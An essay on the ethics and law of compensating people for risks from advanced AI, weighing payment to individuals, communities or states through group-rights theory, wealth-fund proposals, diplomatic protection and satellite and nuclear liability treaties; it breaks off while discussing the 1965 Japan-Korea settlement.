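# Who should receive compensation for AI risk: individuals, states or communities

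## What is compensation for AI risk, and who could be paid it?

Compensation for AI risk is payment that developers of advanced AI would owe to the people their work endangers, whether or not harm occurs. The dangers are mostly catastrophic. AI systems far more capable than humans might escape human control, or someone might use them to kill on a large scale. A few companies build the leading systems, but people all over the world would suffer from a disaster. Writers who think those people are owed compensation have mostly not settled whether it should go to individuals, national governments, or communities such as villages and indigenous peoples.

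Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a child in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a machine superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms humans in all areas, she bears her share of the risk without having been asked. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. This argument will persuade only people who already care about fairness, and the paper assumes, without trying to show it, that superintelligence may arrive this century.

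They then generalise the point into what they call the Risk Compensation Principle. Policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activities expose to risk, to cover the "probabilistic harm they incur". The principle applies with most force where full payment after the event is impossible or unlikely, for example because the victim is dead or the wrongdoer has neither the money nor the insurance to pay. Human extinction is the extreme case of both problems, since it would leave no claimants, no courts and no company to sue.

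The timing is less clear. The girl in the example is paid her share of the gains after the dangerous period, and only if the gains arrive. That is still payment for exposure, since she does not have to be harmed to receive it. But it differs from paying her this year, because an elderly neighbour who dies of a stroke before the gains arrive would get nothing, even though the developers also exposed him to risk in his last years.

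### Paying for risk and paying for harm

Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 neighbours, and each faces a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million in an accident. If the plant pays for harm, it will on average pay one neighbour $1 million after the loss. If it pays for risk, it gives every neighbour $1,000 at the start, and anyone who is later harmed gets nothing more. The expected cost is $1 million either way, but paying for risk means paying 1,000 times as many people. For AI, those people include at least everyone alive when the dangerous transition happens, which is where Bostrom and colleagues set the limit. The choice of recipient therefore matters much more for risk compensation than for an ordinary lawsuit, because the payer has to find everyone exposed to the risk instead of waiting for the injured to come forward.

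In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who impose risks on others may owe compensation. He also recognized that risk poses a problem for a theory based on rights, because its defenders must specify how small a chance of violating a right still counts as violating it.

One doubt is whether a risk that never causes harm calls for compensation. Suppose a girl lives to ninety, no AI ever hurts her, and she never learns that one might have. One view is that she lost nothing, so nobody owes her anything. Another is that she carried a burden that people ordinarily charge for. Workers ask for higher wages to do dangerous jobs, and insurers charge a premium even in a year without a fire. A sceptic can reply that the workers and insurers agreed to a price and she did not, and that everyone imposes small risks on everyone else just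 by driving to work. If each of those risks created a debt, the debts would be endless or would mostly cancel out. Her case is different because a few developers impose the risk on her and she imposes none on them.

Bostrom and colleagues caution in a footnote that charging people for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits they spread, could produce worse incentives than doing neither. A developer could use this against the girl's claim by pointing out that she has already benefited from AI, perhaps through cheaper medicine. That argument mostly affects how much she should get. From here on, this report assumes that some compensation is due on her account.

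### Who gets the girl's share?

The money could go to the girl, to her village, or to the government in Baku. These options are easier to compare if we separate the roles of claiming the money, receiving it and benefiting from it. In everyday cases one person often fills all three, as when an injured man sues, receives the payment and spends it on his own recovery.

The *claim holder* is whoever has the right to the compensation. As Bostrom and colleagues tell the example, that is the girl herself, although states and communities have their own arguments that the wrong was done to them. She cannot bring a claim because she is a child and does not know she has one, so somebody else has to act as *presenter*. This could be the foreign ministry in Baku, a village council, or a lawyer who brings a case for millions of people at once. The *payee* is whoever receives the money, and the *beneficiary*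 is whoever ends up better off.

The payee and the beneficiary can easily be different. The government might accept a payment on the girl's behalf and spend it on an overpriced road that profits a minister's cousin. This can also happen when people are paid directly. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, recalls that after the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers. Although every citizen was a payee, the lasting gains went to the men who became the oligarchs. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which she attributes to public education and a steadier economy.

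A *trustee* holds and spends money for claim holders who do not control it. The girl would probably need one however the money reached her, because of her age. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American nation, pays its members dividends from casino revenue and puts children's shares in trust until they reach adulthood. Yelizarova offers this as a model for sharing AI wealth, partly because tribal law protects the payments.

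How well any route would serve the girl depends on four things. *Leakage* is how much of the money is lost to theft, fraud, bribes or padded contracts along the way. It excludes honest running costs such as bank fees, which need to be counted separately. *Legitimacy* is whether the people concerned accept that whoever decides about the money has the standing to decide. *Feasibility* is partly practical (whether anyone can find the girl, confirm who she is and get money to her) and partly political (whether those who would have to agree to the route ever would). *Representation* is about who speaks for people whose government does not answer to them.

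No route is obviously best on all four criteria. Paying the government in Baku requires only one bank account, but if the villagers cannot remove that government, they have little control over how it uses the money. Paying the girl directly bypasses the officials but requires someone to have a record of her. If the money goes to her village, people there already know she exists, but a headman may favor his own relatives.

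### Whom current proposals would pay

Of the ideas now under discussion, proposals for sharing AI wealth most resemble risk compensation. Five of them cover most of the range of recipients. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, argues for a global dividend. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) calls for a public wealth fund. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a national fund, which his office says would be worth about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford University's AI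 governance initiative, covers sharing between countries.

| Proposal | Source | Whom it would pay | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | O'Keefe and colleagues | Not settled: a distributor chosen later would spend the money for humanity broadly | Lost jobs, inequality, social stability, better norms among developers |
| Global dividend | Yelizarova | Individuals in every country, perhaps the poorest communities first | Shared knowledge, public data and infrastructure; common exposure to economic upheaval |
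| Public wealth fund | OpenAI | Every citizen of one country | A stake in AI-driven growth, including for people who own no shares |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund | Office of Senator Bernie Sanders | A national fund, which then pays people in America | The collective knowledge of humanity; threats to jobs, privacy and mental health |
| AI benefit-sharing framework | Adan and colleagues | No single payee; it sets out what states in the Global Majority (roughly, the developing world) need in order to take part | The exclusion of billions of people from AI's benefits |

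None of these rests mainly on the kind of risk the girl bears. The Windfall Clause comes close briefly in its conclusion, where O'Keefe and colleagues remark that humanity at large "will have borne the risk" of the innovations along the way. The exposure Yelizarova discusses is the risk of losing one's livelihood.

The Windfall Clause is the most exact about what firms would owe, but it is also the vaguest about who would receive the money. A firm would give nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (the output of the whole world economy), then 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes about $488 billion. They say only that the distributor should be effective, accountable and legitimate, and that developers should be comfortable enough with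 it to sign. Requiring the developers' comfort gives the people who impose the risk some say over who hands out the money.

The Collective Intelligence Project objects in *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the staff of one company would end up allocating less than 2% of its profits among billions of people. That percentage applies to a smaller windfall than the one in the illustration, where the firm gives away nearly 10%. The objection about control is stronger, but it is an argument against letting the company allocate the money, not against the clause itself, because a signatory could hand the money to an independent body.

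The two national funds exclude the girl. Sanders says that AI rests on what humanity as a whole has learned and on things that tens of millions of people have created. That premise also covers people in other countries, but he proposes to pay only Americans. The reason is probably feasibility, since Congress can tax American companies and has voters who would welcome the dividend. A payout of 5% a year on $7 trillion comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person.

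Even within the United States, it is not quite settled who would be paid. Senator Sanders's office promises a payment to everyone in America, while Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes dividends to taxpayers, which would leave out most children. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* splits the annual payout between direct payments and other measures, such as health care, education and housing. Prospect magazine points out that this is a choice between two existing models, Norway's fund, which supports a welfare state, and Alaska's, which sends residents a yearly payment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control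 Congress.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders quotes OpenAI's proposal for a fund that "provides every citizen" with a stake. OpenAI calls its ideas early and exploratory. Sanders also quotes Anthropic, which has proposed national sovereign wealth funds that hold stakes in AI. The plural "funds" suggests that other countries could have their own, but it is unclear from the wording how a fund in Azerbaijan, for example, would acquire the shares. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, separately floated giving the US government 5% of the company, which would make the government itself the payee.

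Money has to be collected before it can be shared, which favours governments that can tax AI companies or own part of them. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models how productive AI would have to become to fund a transfer worth 11% of American GDP. At today's rate of public capture (the share of AI income that the state collects, which Nayebi puts at roughly 15%), AI would need to be between five and seven times as productive as present automation on the tasks it takes over. If the capture rate rose to 33%, AI would need to be about 3.2 times as productive. Nayebi states that the threshold does not identify the right recipients. The US government may well be best placed to collect the money, but that does not show that it should keep the money for its own citizens.

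### Why the ground matters for the recipient

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the fullest recent argument that everyone should gain from advanced AI, also gives risk little attention. It offers five other reasons. First, people have human rights to essential goods, and technology is often the best means of supplying them. Second, developers could do vast good while giving up comparatively little. Third, place of birth shapes people's prospects far too much. Fourth, every invention draws on a common stock of knowledge, which the paper calls the global tree of knowledge. Fifth, the rules of the world economy are unjust, so those who do well under them should help to correct the injustice. "The Imposition of Risk" appears only near the end, in a list of further arguments that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not develop, where they say that compensation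 is potentially due to those affected. They also decline to choose a mechanism for sharing the benefits, and would accept free access, public services or cash, provided people actually benefit.

These grounds would entitle different people to compensation. If developers owe money for lost work, they owe it to workers who lose their jobs, which excludes the girl because she has no job. The human rights ground would cover her while she is poor, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that it no longer applies once people's basic needs are met.

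Compensating people for their contributions to shared knowledge seems more generous, but its proponents themselves ask whether fishers, farmers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands really contribute to breakthroughs in AI. They answer partly on practical grounds, arguing that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so it is best to make sure everyone benefits. For children, they fall back on the need to invest in the health of the whole system of knowledge. That is perhaps a reason to build schools, but a weaker reason to send money to a particular child.

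A person exposed to AI risk could claim compensation for it even if she has contributed nothing, kept her job and is not poor. People who think duties arise only from wrongs, a view that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh associate with Nozick, should also find this claim hard to dismiss, because it begins with something developers do to her. However, exposure alone may not create a claim, and any claim it does create shrinks as AI gets safer, whereas a debt for shared knowledge would stay the same size.

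### What people say they would prefer

*Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey about AI wealth that the Collective Intelligence Project conducted with the Windfall Trust, covering 1,041 people in 64 countries. When asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs and 13% chose payment for the use of personal data. Exposure to catastrophe is not among the reported reasons. The Project concludes that people want a return on a common inheritance rather than compensation, which it thinks leads to temporary, conditional safety nets tied to harm. That criticism is fair for compensation for lost jobs, but compensation for risk does not depend on harm having occurred, and it would last as long as the exposure did.

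The answers about recipients seem to conflict. When asked what they would want for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents picked free public services and 10% picked cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people and 9% wanted government grants or better public services. The Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. This fits its other findings that 56% distrust their government to do what is right, and that corruption in handing out the money was the most common worry about an AI wealth fund, at 48.7%. When asked how to choose a council to run a large fund, 48% preferred selection for expertise, 34% preferred elections and 11% preferred appointment by governments.

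The Project says that its survey is not a representative poll. It recruited respondents through Prolific, an online panel, and two-thirds of them were under 35. They were mostly urban and had reliable internet access, so the survey probably missed villagers like the girl's family.

The split between services and cash could also have an explanation other than distrust. The first question was about one's own community after many jobs had gone, and the second was about a distant fund serving the whole world. Someone could reasonably think that governments should run hospitals and that a global fund, which has no hospitals, should send money. If respondents reasoned this way, the 67% is weaker evidence of how people regard their governments than the Project supposes.

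## Who is wronged: a person, a state or a community?

People's preferences about how the money is delivered do not determine who is owed it. The girl in the Azerbaijani village could say AI developers have endangered her life. Her village could say they have endangered its language and customs, and the government in Baku could say they have endangered its power to govern. Each complaint might be sound, but a scheme that paid all three in full could pay for the same danger more than once.

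Someone may be owed compensation without having been wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* distinguishes reparation, which someone owes only after acting wrongly, from compensation, which makes up for a loss whatever its cause. A man lost in the wilderness who uses a stranger's property to save his life is excused, but he may still owe the owner compensation. Developers could likewise owe compensation for AI risk even if they were justified in building AI. Who should receive it would depend on whose interests they put at risk.

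### Can anyone but a person have a claim?

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule describe three answers in *Reparations for Slavery and Other Historical Injustices* (2003), as summarised in course notes from Pomona College. Hard ethical individualists hold that only individual people have rights or duties. Soft ethical individualists extend rights and duties to groups that people join by choice, and to corporate bodies such as companies and governments, whose shareholders or citizens inherit the gains and losses. Ethical collectivists also include nations and races, because they think people draw their identity from such groups.

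On the hard view, only the girl can have a claim. On the soft view, the Azerbaijani state can too, and perhaps a village council if it has rules and officers. Collectivists could add everyone who shares her language, even if those speakers have no organisation.

Hard individualism is difficult to apply to AI risk because the debtors are companies. A hard individualist cannot say that a company owes the girl anything, and would have to divide the debt among its executives, engineers and investors. Anyone who skips that step has accepted that some groups have duties, and needs a reason to deny that other groups have claims. In a second set of notes from Pomona College, one student doubted that soft individualism is a stable position. He thought that it would turn into either hard individualism or collectivism when challenged.

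A view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives a reason to treat debts and claims differently, though. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit accept that organised groups such as states, churches and companies can form beliefs, act on them and honour obligations. They also think that something is good only if it is good for individual people or other sentient beings. Because groups tend to be more powerful than individuals, List and Pettit would give groups fewer rights than people have, without reducing groups' responsibilities to match. On this view, a company can owe the girl money even though her government has no equal claim to it.

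According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on black reparations, John Locke held that a magistrate may pardon a criminal because people have given him their common right to punish. But he may not waive the reparation due to the injured person, because the right to it belongs to that person alone. If the claim is the girl's, and Locke's account holds for risk as well as injury, Baku could decide not to prosecute an AI company but could not give up her compensation in return for a new data centre.

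Individualism also fits AI risk better than it fits most demands for reparations, which concern people long dead. Wheeler (1997), in *Reparations Reconstructed*, argues that an event before a person's conception cannot wrong that person, since without it they would almost certainly not exist. For example, his grandfather unjustly lost a farm in Virginia, so the family moved to Ohio, where his mother met his father. Only a community lasts long enough to have suffered an old injustice and still be owed something, and Wheeler doubts that even communities can hold such claims. Gray, in *A No-Excuse Approach to Transitional Justice*, blames objections rooted in ethical individualism for the failure of most reparations claims. The successful claims he mentions were made by interned Japanese Americans and by European Jews against Germany, and both groups included surviving victims. The people now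 exposed to AI risk are alive too, so no lasting community has to stand in for them.

Young children are a harder case. Wenar (2006), in *Reparations for the Future*, defends a limited principle that an unjustly harmed person or corporate body should be restored to its earlier position, to the extent that the harm upset its reasonable expectations. He thinks this principle does not help people born into slavery or colonial rule, because they never had a better position to lose. They may have a different kind of claim, to a fair share of resources. A girl born in 2026 has never lived in a world without AI risk, so by the same reasoning her grandfather might have a claim to compensation and she might not. But each more dangerous system built after her birth raises her risk, and the lower risk she faced before each increase is an earlier position in Wenar's sense, even if she was only a year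 old at the time.

### Claims that people hold together

A group right belongs to the group itself rather than to its members. Many rights that depend on membership still belong to individuals. For example, a citizen's right to vote is her own, although she has it only because she belongs to a state.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the most influential test for a collective right. It has three conditions:

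- Some interest of human beings justifies placing other people under a duty.
- The interest is one that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good. A public good is open to every member, and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others.
- No single member's interest in that good is enough by itself to justify the duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on group rights gives the example of a city whose heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways would not be enough to oblige the city to build them, but the combined interests of all the pedestrians might be. In that case, the pedestrians would hold a right as a group that none of them holds individually.

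Peter Jones, another philosopher, distinguishes collective and corporate conceptions of such a right. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and the group has no moral standing beyond theirs. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single body, as a person would. A football club fits the corporate conception better, because it can have an interest in dropping a member from the team.

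The distinction between joint and corporate claims matters when a member disagrees with the rest. In *Group rights and shared interests*, Adina Preda follows Jones in noting that members cannot hold a joint right against one of themselves, since that member would then have a right against herself. The headman therefore cannot override the girl's claim if the village has only a joint claim, but if it has a corporate one, the village's interests can compete with hers and she may well lose.

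### The risk of death

On Raz's account, a person has a right of her own when her interest is reason enough to place somebody else under a duty. Suppose an AI experiment endangered only the girl, with a 1% chance of killing her, and nobody asked her permission. Most people who accept risk compensation at all would say the developer owes her something. If the experiment also endangered eight billion other people, she would still hold that claim individually. The compensation she claims is not a public good either, since nobody else can spend a dollar paid to her.

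A sceptic could argue that the claim is collective when the risk to each person is small. If the girl faces a one-in-a-million chance of a loss worth $1 million, the developer owes her about a dollar, and nobody would build a worldwide payment system to deliver one dollar. If eight billion people face the same risk, the total is $8 billion and the system might be worth building. The duty then seems to exist only because so many people are exposed.

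I do not think that follows. Preda points out that in a class action, it may take many people's interests together to establish that a company breached its duty, yet each person's right remains her own. The number of claimants affects whether the money is worth collecting, but not who is owed it.

The right to demand that developers make their systems safer, or stop building them, could be collective even though the right to payment is individual. Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good, because nobody can supply it to one villager and withhold it from her neighbours. One person's interest in safety may not be enough to justify halting work that could benefit billions, but everyone's interests together might be. This is open to dispute, since the philosopher Denise Réaume treats clean air, which is also a public good, as something to which each person can have a right.

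### The loss of a language

Suppose the girl's village speaks a language found nowhere else. The language could die out if an AI disaster scattered its few hundred speakers, or if children grew up with AI tutors that work only in larger languages. Paying each villager for the risk to her life would not cover this loss, because she could survive and still lose her language.

Raz's conditions fit this case fairly well. The villagers have an interest in being able to keep speaking their language. The language is a public good among them, and Réaume would call it a participatory good because each speaker can enjoy it only if others speak it too. One old man's wish to keep his language would probably not oblige a developer to pay for a school, recordings and software that works in it, but the wishes of the whole village might.

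For Raz, the size of a group affects both whether it has a right and how weighty that right is. This has an awkward result, because a language with 300 speakers is more likely to disappear than one with ten million, yet its speakers would have the weaker claim. Advocates of small communities could give each speaker's interest more weight because the danger is greater. They could also stop counting speakers and argue that the language has value of its own, as the legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović does for national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups. This second argument gives up the advantage of Raz's approach, which is that nobody has to believe a group matters apart from its members.

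Preda objects to the joint claim itself. Adding up many weak interests may justify a duty, but in her view it does not create a new interest that belongs to everyone together. Outsiders cannot speak a community's language for it. They can only provide money for schools or broadcasts, and she treats a claim to that money as a claim by individuals to their share of resources. If there is an interest beyond those of the members, the group must hold it as a single body. She also argues that if a joint right depends on every member, it should vanish when one member leaves.

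Preda's argument casts some doubt on the term "collective right", but it affects the payment less. Even if three hundred villagers each have an individual share in a village school, those shares still have to be spent on one school. The argument would make a difference if a villager asked for her share in cash. She seems to have some case on Preda's account, but she has none on Raz's, because on his account the villagers have a right to the school.

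#### Who belongs to the group?

Unclear group membership is a larger practical problem. It is hard to say whether the villager's cousins in Baku, who understand the language but never speak it, count as members. Wheeler thinks people belong to too many communities for compensating communities to work. His own ancestors include both the Picts and the Celts who took their land, so he would owe compensation to himself. If a community counts only when its members are conscious of belonging to it, activists can create a claim by reviving an old identity and, worse, an oppressor can reduce what it owes by destroying one.

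These objections are weaker against claims about AI risk than against claims about ancient conquests. A fund could base membership on who used a language before payments were announced, which would remove most of the incentive to invent a community. That test would not help people whose government had already suppressed their language, so the fund would need other evidence for them, such as old school records or their parents' speech.

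Some people belong to several groups, and others reject the group that outsiders assign to them. Membership in two language communities need not lead to double payment if each community receives a different good, such as a school in its own language, but it would if each received a sum per head and counted the same person. A woman who has left her village and rejects its customs may decline to use the village school, but she should not have to rejoin to be compensated for the risk to her life. This is a good reason to keep the claim about death individual. Members of ethnic and religious groups often cannot leave as they would leave a club, and critics of group rights worry that such rights strengthen conservative leaders against women and dissenters.

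American practice partly resembles this division between losses. *Reconsidering Reparations* (Brophy, 2006) reprints Posner and Vermeule's list of reparations programmes, which includes about $800 million for Indian tribes whose land was taken by force or deception. Japanese Americans interned during the war received $20,000 each, and people exposed to radiation from nuclear tests or mining received between $50,000 and $100,000 each. Brophy criticises the list as incomplete. It also does not prove that Congress chose the right recipients, since individual members of the tribes lost homes and livelihoods too.

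### The loss of the power to govern

A state has its own interests in security, a tax base and the capacity to govern. AI could threaten all three. Someone might use it to attack the power grid, or work might shift from taxpaying employees to software owned abroad. Officials might come to depend on a foreign AI system that they can neither inspect nor replace. The question is how much a state can claim beyond what its citizens can claim for themselves.

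A state's interest in security gives it little claim of its own, because that interest is largely in protecting its citizens' lives, and citizens already have claims for the risk to their lives. The state can still claim for its own spending, provided that taxpayers do not also claim for it individually. If Azerbaijan spends $50 million on protecting its grid from AI-enabled attacks, for example, no villager's compensation for the risk of death includes that money.

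Double counting is easiest to see in the tax base. Suppose that the girl's father earns $10,000 a year, pays $2,000 of it in tax and has a one-in-ten chance of losing a year's work to AI. His expected loss before tax is $1,000. If a developer pays him $1,000 and the state taxes it at the usual rate, the state receives $200 and loses nothing on average. Paying the state another $200 for the risk to its tax base would count the same loss twice. The developer could instead pay the father $800 tax-free and send $200 to the state.

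Claims over tax-funded services need the same care. A citizen could claim for the risk of a worse clinic, or the state could claim the revenue that would have paid for it, but they should not both receive the full amount. In general, each interest should be compensated once, and a group should claim only what its members' separate claims leave out. Someone has to see all the claims together to apply this rule, because if villages, ministries and individuals apply to different funds, nobody may notice that all three are claiming for the same clinic.

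A country's capacity to govern is harder to divide into individual claims. Suppose a developer has compensated every Azerbaijani for the risks to life, work and public services, but the country may still lose control of its own laws because its officials cannot run anything without a foreign company's system. Citizens would risk losing their say in their common affairs. No single citizen could have a right that the nation govern itself, since that would give one person authority over everyone else's political life. The case meets all of Raz's conditions, so a collective claim remains after the individual claims are settled.

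What remains seems to belong to the people, though, and not to their government. If every citizen had received full compensation and had freely voted to merge with another country, the ministries in Baku would lose all their power, but I cannot see that anyone would owe them money for it. List and Pettit could agree, since they would give states only those rights that benefit individual people. *Social groups and normative individualism* accepts that value ultimately lies in individuals, but argues that groups can still be irreducible subjects of concern when people decide what to do. Someone who agrees might accept that a state has a claim in its own right, perhaps because it will go on shaping lives long after its present citizens are dead.

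Kok-Chor Tan, a philosopher who writes about colonialism, gives another reason why a claim could last. He argues that the people or nation suffered the injury and still exists, so its present members can claim on its behalf even if nobody wronged them personally. Wenar replies that injustice can also create peoples. Colonial subjects from separate kingdoms often became one nation by resisting foreign rule, and it is hard to say that colonialism harmed a nation that did not exist before it. This is less of a problem for AI risk, because the nations exposed to it already exist. A lasting claim holder would also be useful if payments took decades, because many of the people first exposed would die before they were paid.

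### Why the claim holder need not be the payee

Even if the claim for the risk of death is the girl's alone, the money might still rightly go to her government. Preda cites Raz's example of a journalist's right not to name her sources, which belongs to the journalist but is justified partly by the public's interest in a free press. A treaty could similarly make a state the legal owner of a payment that only its citizens' exposure justifies. The state would then owe it to its citizens to use the money for them. It could justifiably receive the money only if they authorised it to, if paying the state is the most convenient route, or if the best form of payment is a public good.

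Authorisation requires that the person, or a suitable guardian if she is a child, understood what she was agreeing to and could have refused. Winning an election gives a government some authority to collect money for its citizens, although few of them will have voted with compensation for AI risk in mind. An unelected government does not have even that authority. The scope of the authorisation also matters, since villagers who let the government in Baku collect their money have not also let it accept half the amount in full settlement. Where people hold a claim jointly, a majority may be able to decide about it for everyone, but it cannot give up a member's separate claim for the risk to her own life.

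Paying through the state for convenience does not require consent, but it does require evidence that the girl will end up with more than the available alternatives would leave her, after leakage and running costs. Showing that one bank transfer to Baku is cheaper for the company than millions of small payments is not enough, because the company keeps that saving unless it passes some of it on. The debt should also last until the money reaches her. If a man pays a debt through a courier he has chosen, and the courier steals the money, he still owes it. A company that chooses to pay through a ministry should bear the same risk.

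The case for a public good is that pooled money can buy things that small individual payments cannot. A villager cannot do much with a few dollars, but a thousand such payments might equip a clinic, and a whole country's might fund defences against engineered pandemics. Brophy quotes the lawyer Charles Ogletree, who argued that cheques to individuals would not solve the problems of black Americans and that the money should support local health care, education and housing. Brophy also ranks payments to communities as less controversial than payments to individuals. That may make them easier to pass, but it does not show that the recipients would choose them.

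The clinic compensates the girl only if it is worth at least as much to her as the cash would have been, she can reach it, and the government was not going to build it anyway. If the health ministry accepts $1 million from the developers for a new clinic and cuts its own clinic budget by $1 million, the village gets a clinic it would have had without the developers' money, and the compensation has gone to whatever the ministry bought instead. People who live too far away to use the clinic, or who have moved abroad, would need another form of payment.

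Recipients also need some control over what they are given. In the nineteenth century the American Colonization Society, whose founders included slaveholders, helped to settle free black Americans in Liberia. Martin Delany and other black nationalists wanted a territory where they could govern themselves, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on black reparations, they refused Liberia because they believed that the colonisers controlled its government and that the scheme served the slaveholders. An AI company that offered free use of its own chatbot as compensation would invite similar suspicion because, although the girl might find it useful, the company would also gain a customer.

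## What happens when a state claims for its people?

When a foreign state injures someone, the usual way to get her compensation is for her own government to demand it, which international lawyers call diplomatic protection. Her government takes up the injury as its own claim, so it presents the claim, holds it and receives any payment. She then depends on her government to pass the money on.

### How a person's injury becomes a state's claim

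Suppose an AI system built in California causes an explosion at a chemical plant near the girl's village, and she loses her sight. Under diplomatic protection, Azerbaijan has to claim against the United States rather than the developer, and show that the American government broke a duty under international law, perhaps by failing to supervise a company it knew to be reckless. The girl has to be an Azerbaijani national, and normally she would have to try the American courts first. But the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, makes an exception in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection for people who had no relevant connection with the country they blame. She would probably qualify, since she has never had anything to do with the United States.

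Azerbaijan's government then decides whether to claim, and if it does, the law treats her injury as an injury to Azerbaijan. The classic authority is the Mavrommatis case of 1924. Mavrommatis, a Greek businessman, held Ottoman concessions for public works in Jerusalem and Jaffa, and Greece complained that Britain, which by then governed Palestine, would not honour them. The Permanent Court of International Justice could hear only disputes between states, and this one had begun between a businessman and a government. The court accepted the case because a state that takes up a subject's case "is in reality asserting its own rights". The next year it ruled that Britain had breached its obligations over the Jerusalem concessions, but it awarded Greece no money because nobody had proved that the breach caused Mavrommatis any loss.

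Because the claim belongs to the state, the state controls it. In the Barcelona Traction case (1970), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held that a government alone decides whether to protect its national, how far and for how long. The government in Baku could refuse to act, drop the case in exchange for a trade deal, or settle for a tenth of the girl's loss. If it won, the court would base the payment on her loss, but on the classic view international law gives her no right to any of it.

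Article 19 of the Commission's 2006 articles recommends that a state give due consideration to claiming, especially after a significant injury. The state should take account, where feasible, of what injured people think about whether to claim and what to ask for, and give them any compensation it obtains, less reasonable deductions. These are only recommendations, and states have never turned the articles into a treaty, so a government that keeps the money does not break international law by ignoring Article 19. The ICJ has moved a little in the same direction. When it awarded Guinea $95,000 in 2012 for Congo's treatment of a businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, it recorded that the money was meant to repair his injury, though it did not order Guinea to pay him.

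Diplomatic protection requires an injury. If AI developers have endangered an Azerbaijani girl but not yet harmed her, Azerbaijan would struggle to show one. States would therefore probably need a new treaty to collect compensation for risk, and the treaty would have to settle who brings the claim.

### Treaties for satellites and reactors

Governments have written treaties for two dangerous technologies, and they gave the right to claim to different parties. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault, and the treaty sets no upper limit. States make the claims through diplomatic channels, without anyone having to go to court first. If the victim's own state does not claim, the state where the damage happened may do so, and if neither claims, the state where the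 victim lives may.

Canada invoked the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over the country's northern territories in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in full settlement. Three years is fast for an international claim, and no private person could have obtained the money from the Soviet Union. But Canada was recovering its own spending, so the case doesn't show whether a government would pass on money it collected for injured people.

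The nuclear liability conventions, beginning with the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, let victims sue the operator of the power plant. The operator alone is liable, without proof of fault, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. It must carry insurance, and the law may cap what it owes. Victims from any member country generally sue in the courts of the country where the accident happened. They keep control of their claims, but each needs a lawyer there. If the cap is $1 billion and the damage is $100 billion, they recover 1% of their losses. A 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention also lets a state sue for its nationals or residents if they consent.

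Recent work on AI leans towards the nuclear approach, with reservations. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines liability for AI harms that cross borders and offers civil nuclear insurance as a possible model, in which private insurers pay first, national funds pool what remains, and states jointly back both. But Tran deliberately does not propose a design, and warns that if governments underwrite AI companies, the public could carry the losses while the companies keep the profits. The paper's account of how companies build AI also suggests that liability would be harder to assign than for a nuclear plant, which has one operator. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a Meta model and the chatbot gives bad advice, the firm's liability may be fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled.

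That difficulty is smaller for the catastrophic risks that concern the girl, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and a treaty could name whoever trained a model as its operator. The larger gap is that both sets of treaties pay only for damage, so neither would give her anything merely for living under the risk.

### What South Koreans gave up in 1965

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945 and, during the Second World War, forced large numbers of Koreans to work in its mines and factories or serve in its army. In June 1965 Japan and South Korea restored relations and signed a lump-sum settlement, in which one payment between states closes many claims at once. Japan promised $300 million in grants, delivered over ten years as Japanese goods and services, and $200 million in low-interest loans. In return, the two governments agreed that all claims between the countries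 and their nationals were settled "completely and finally".

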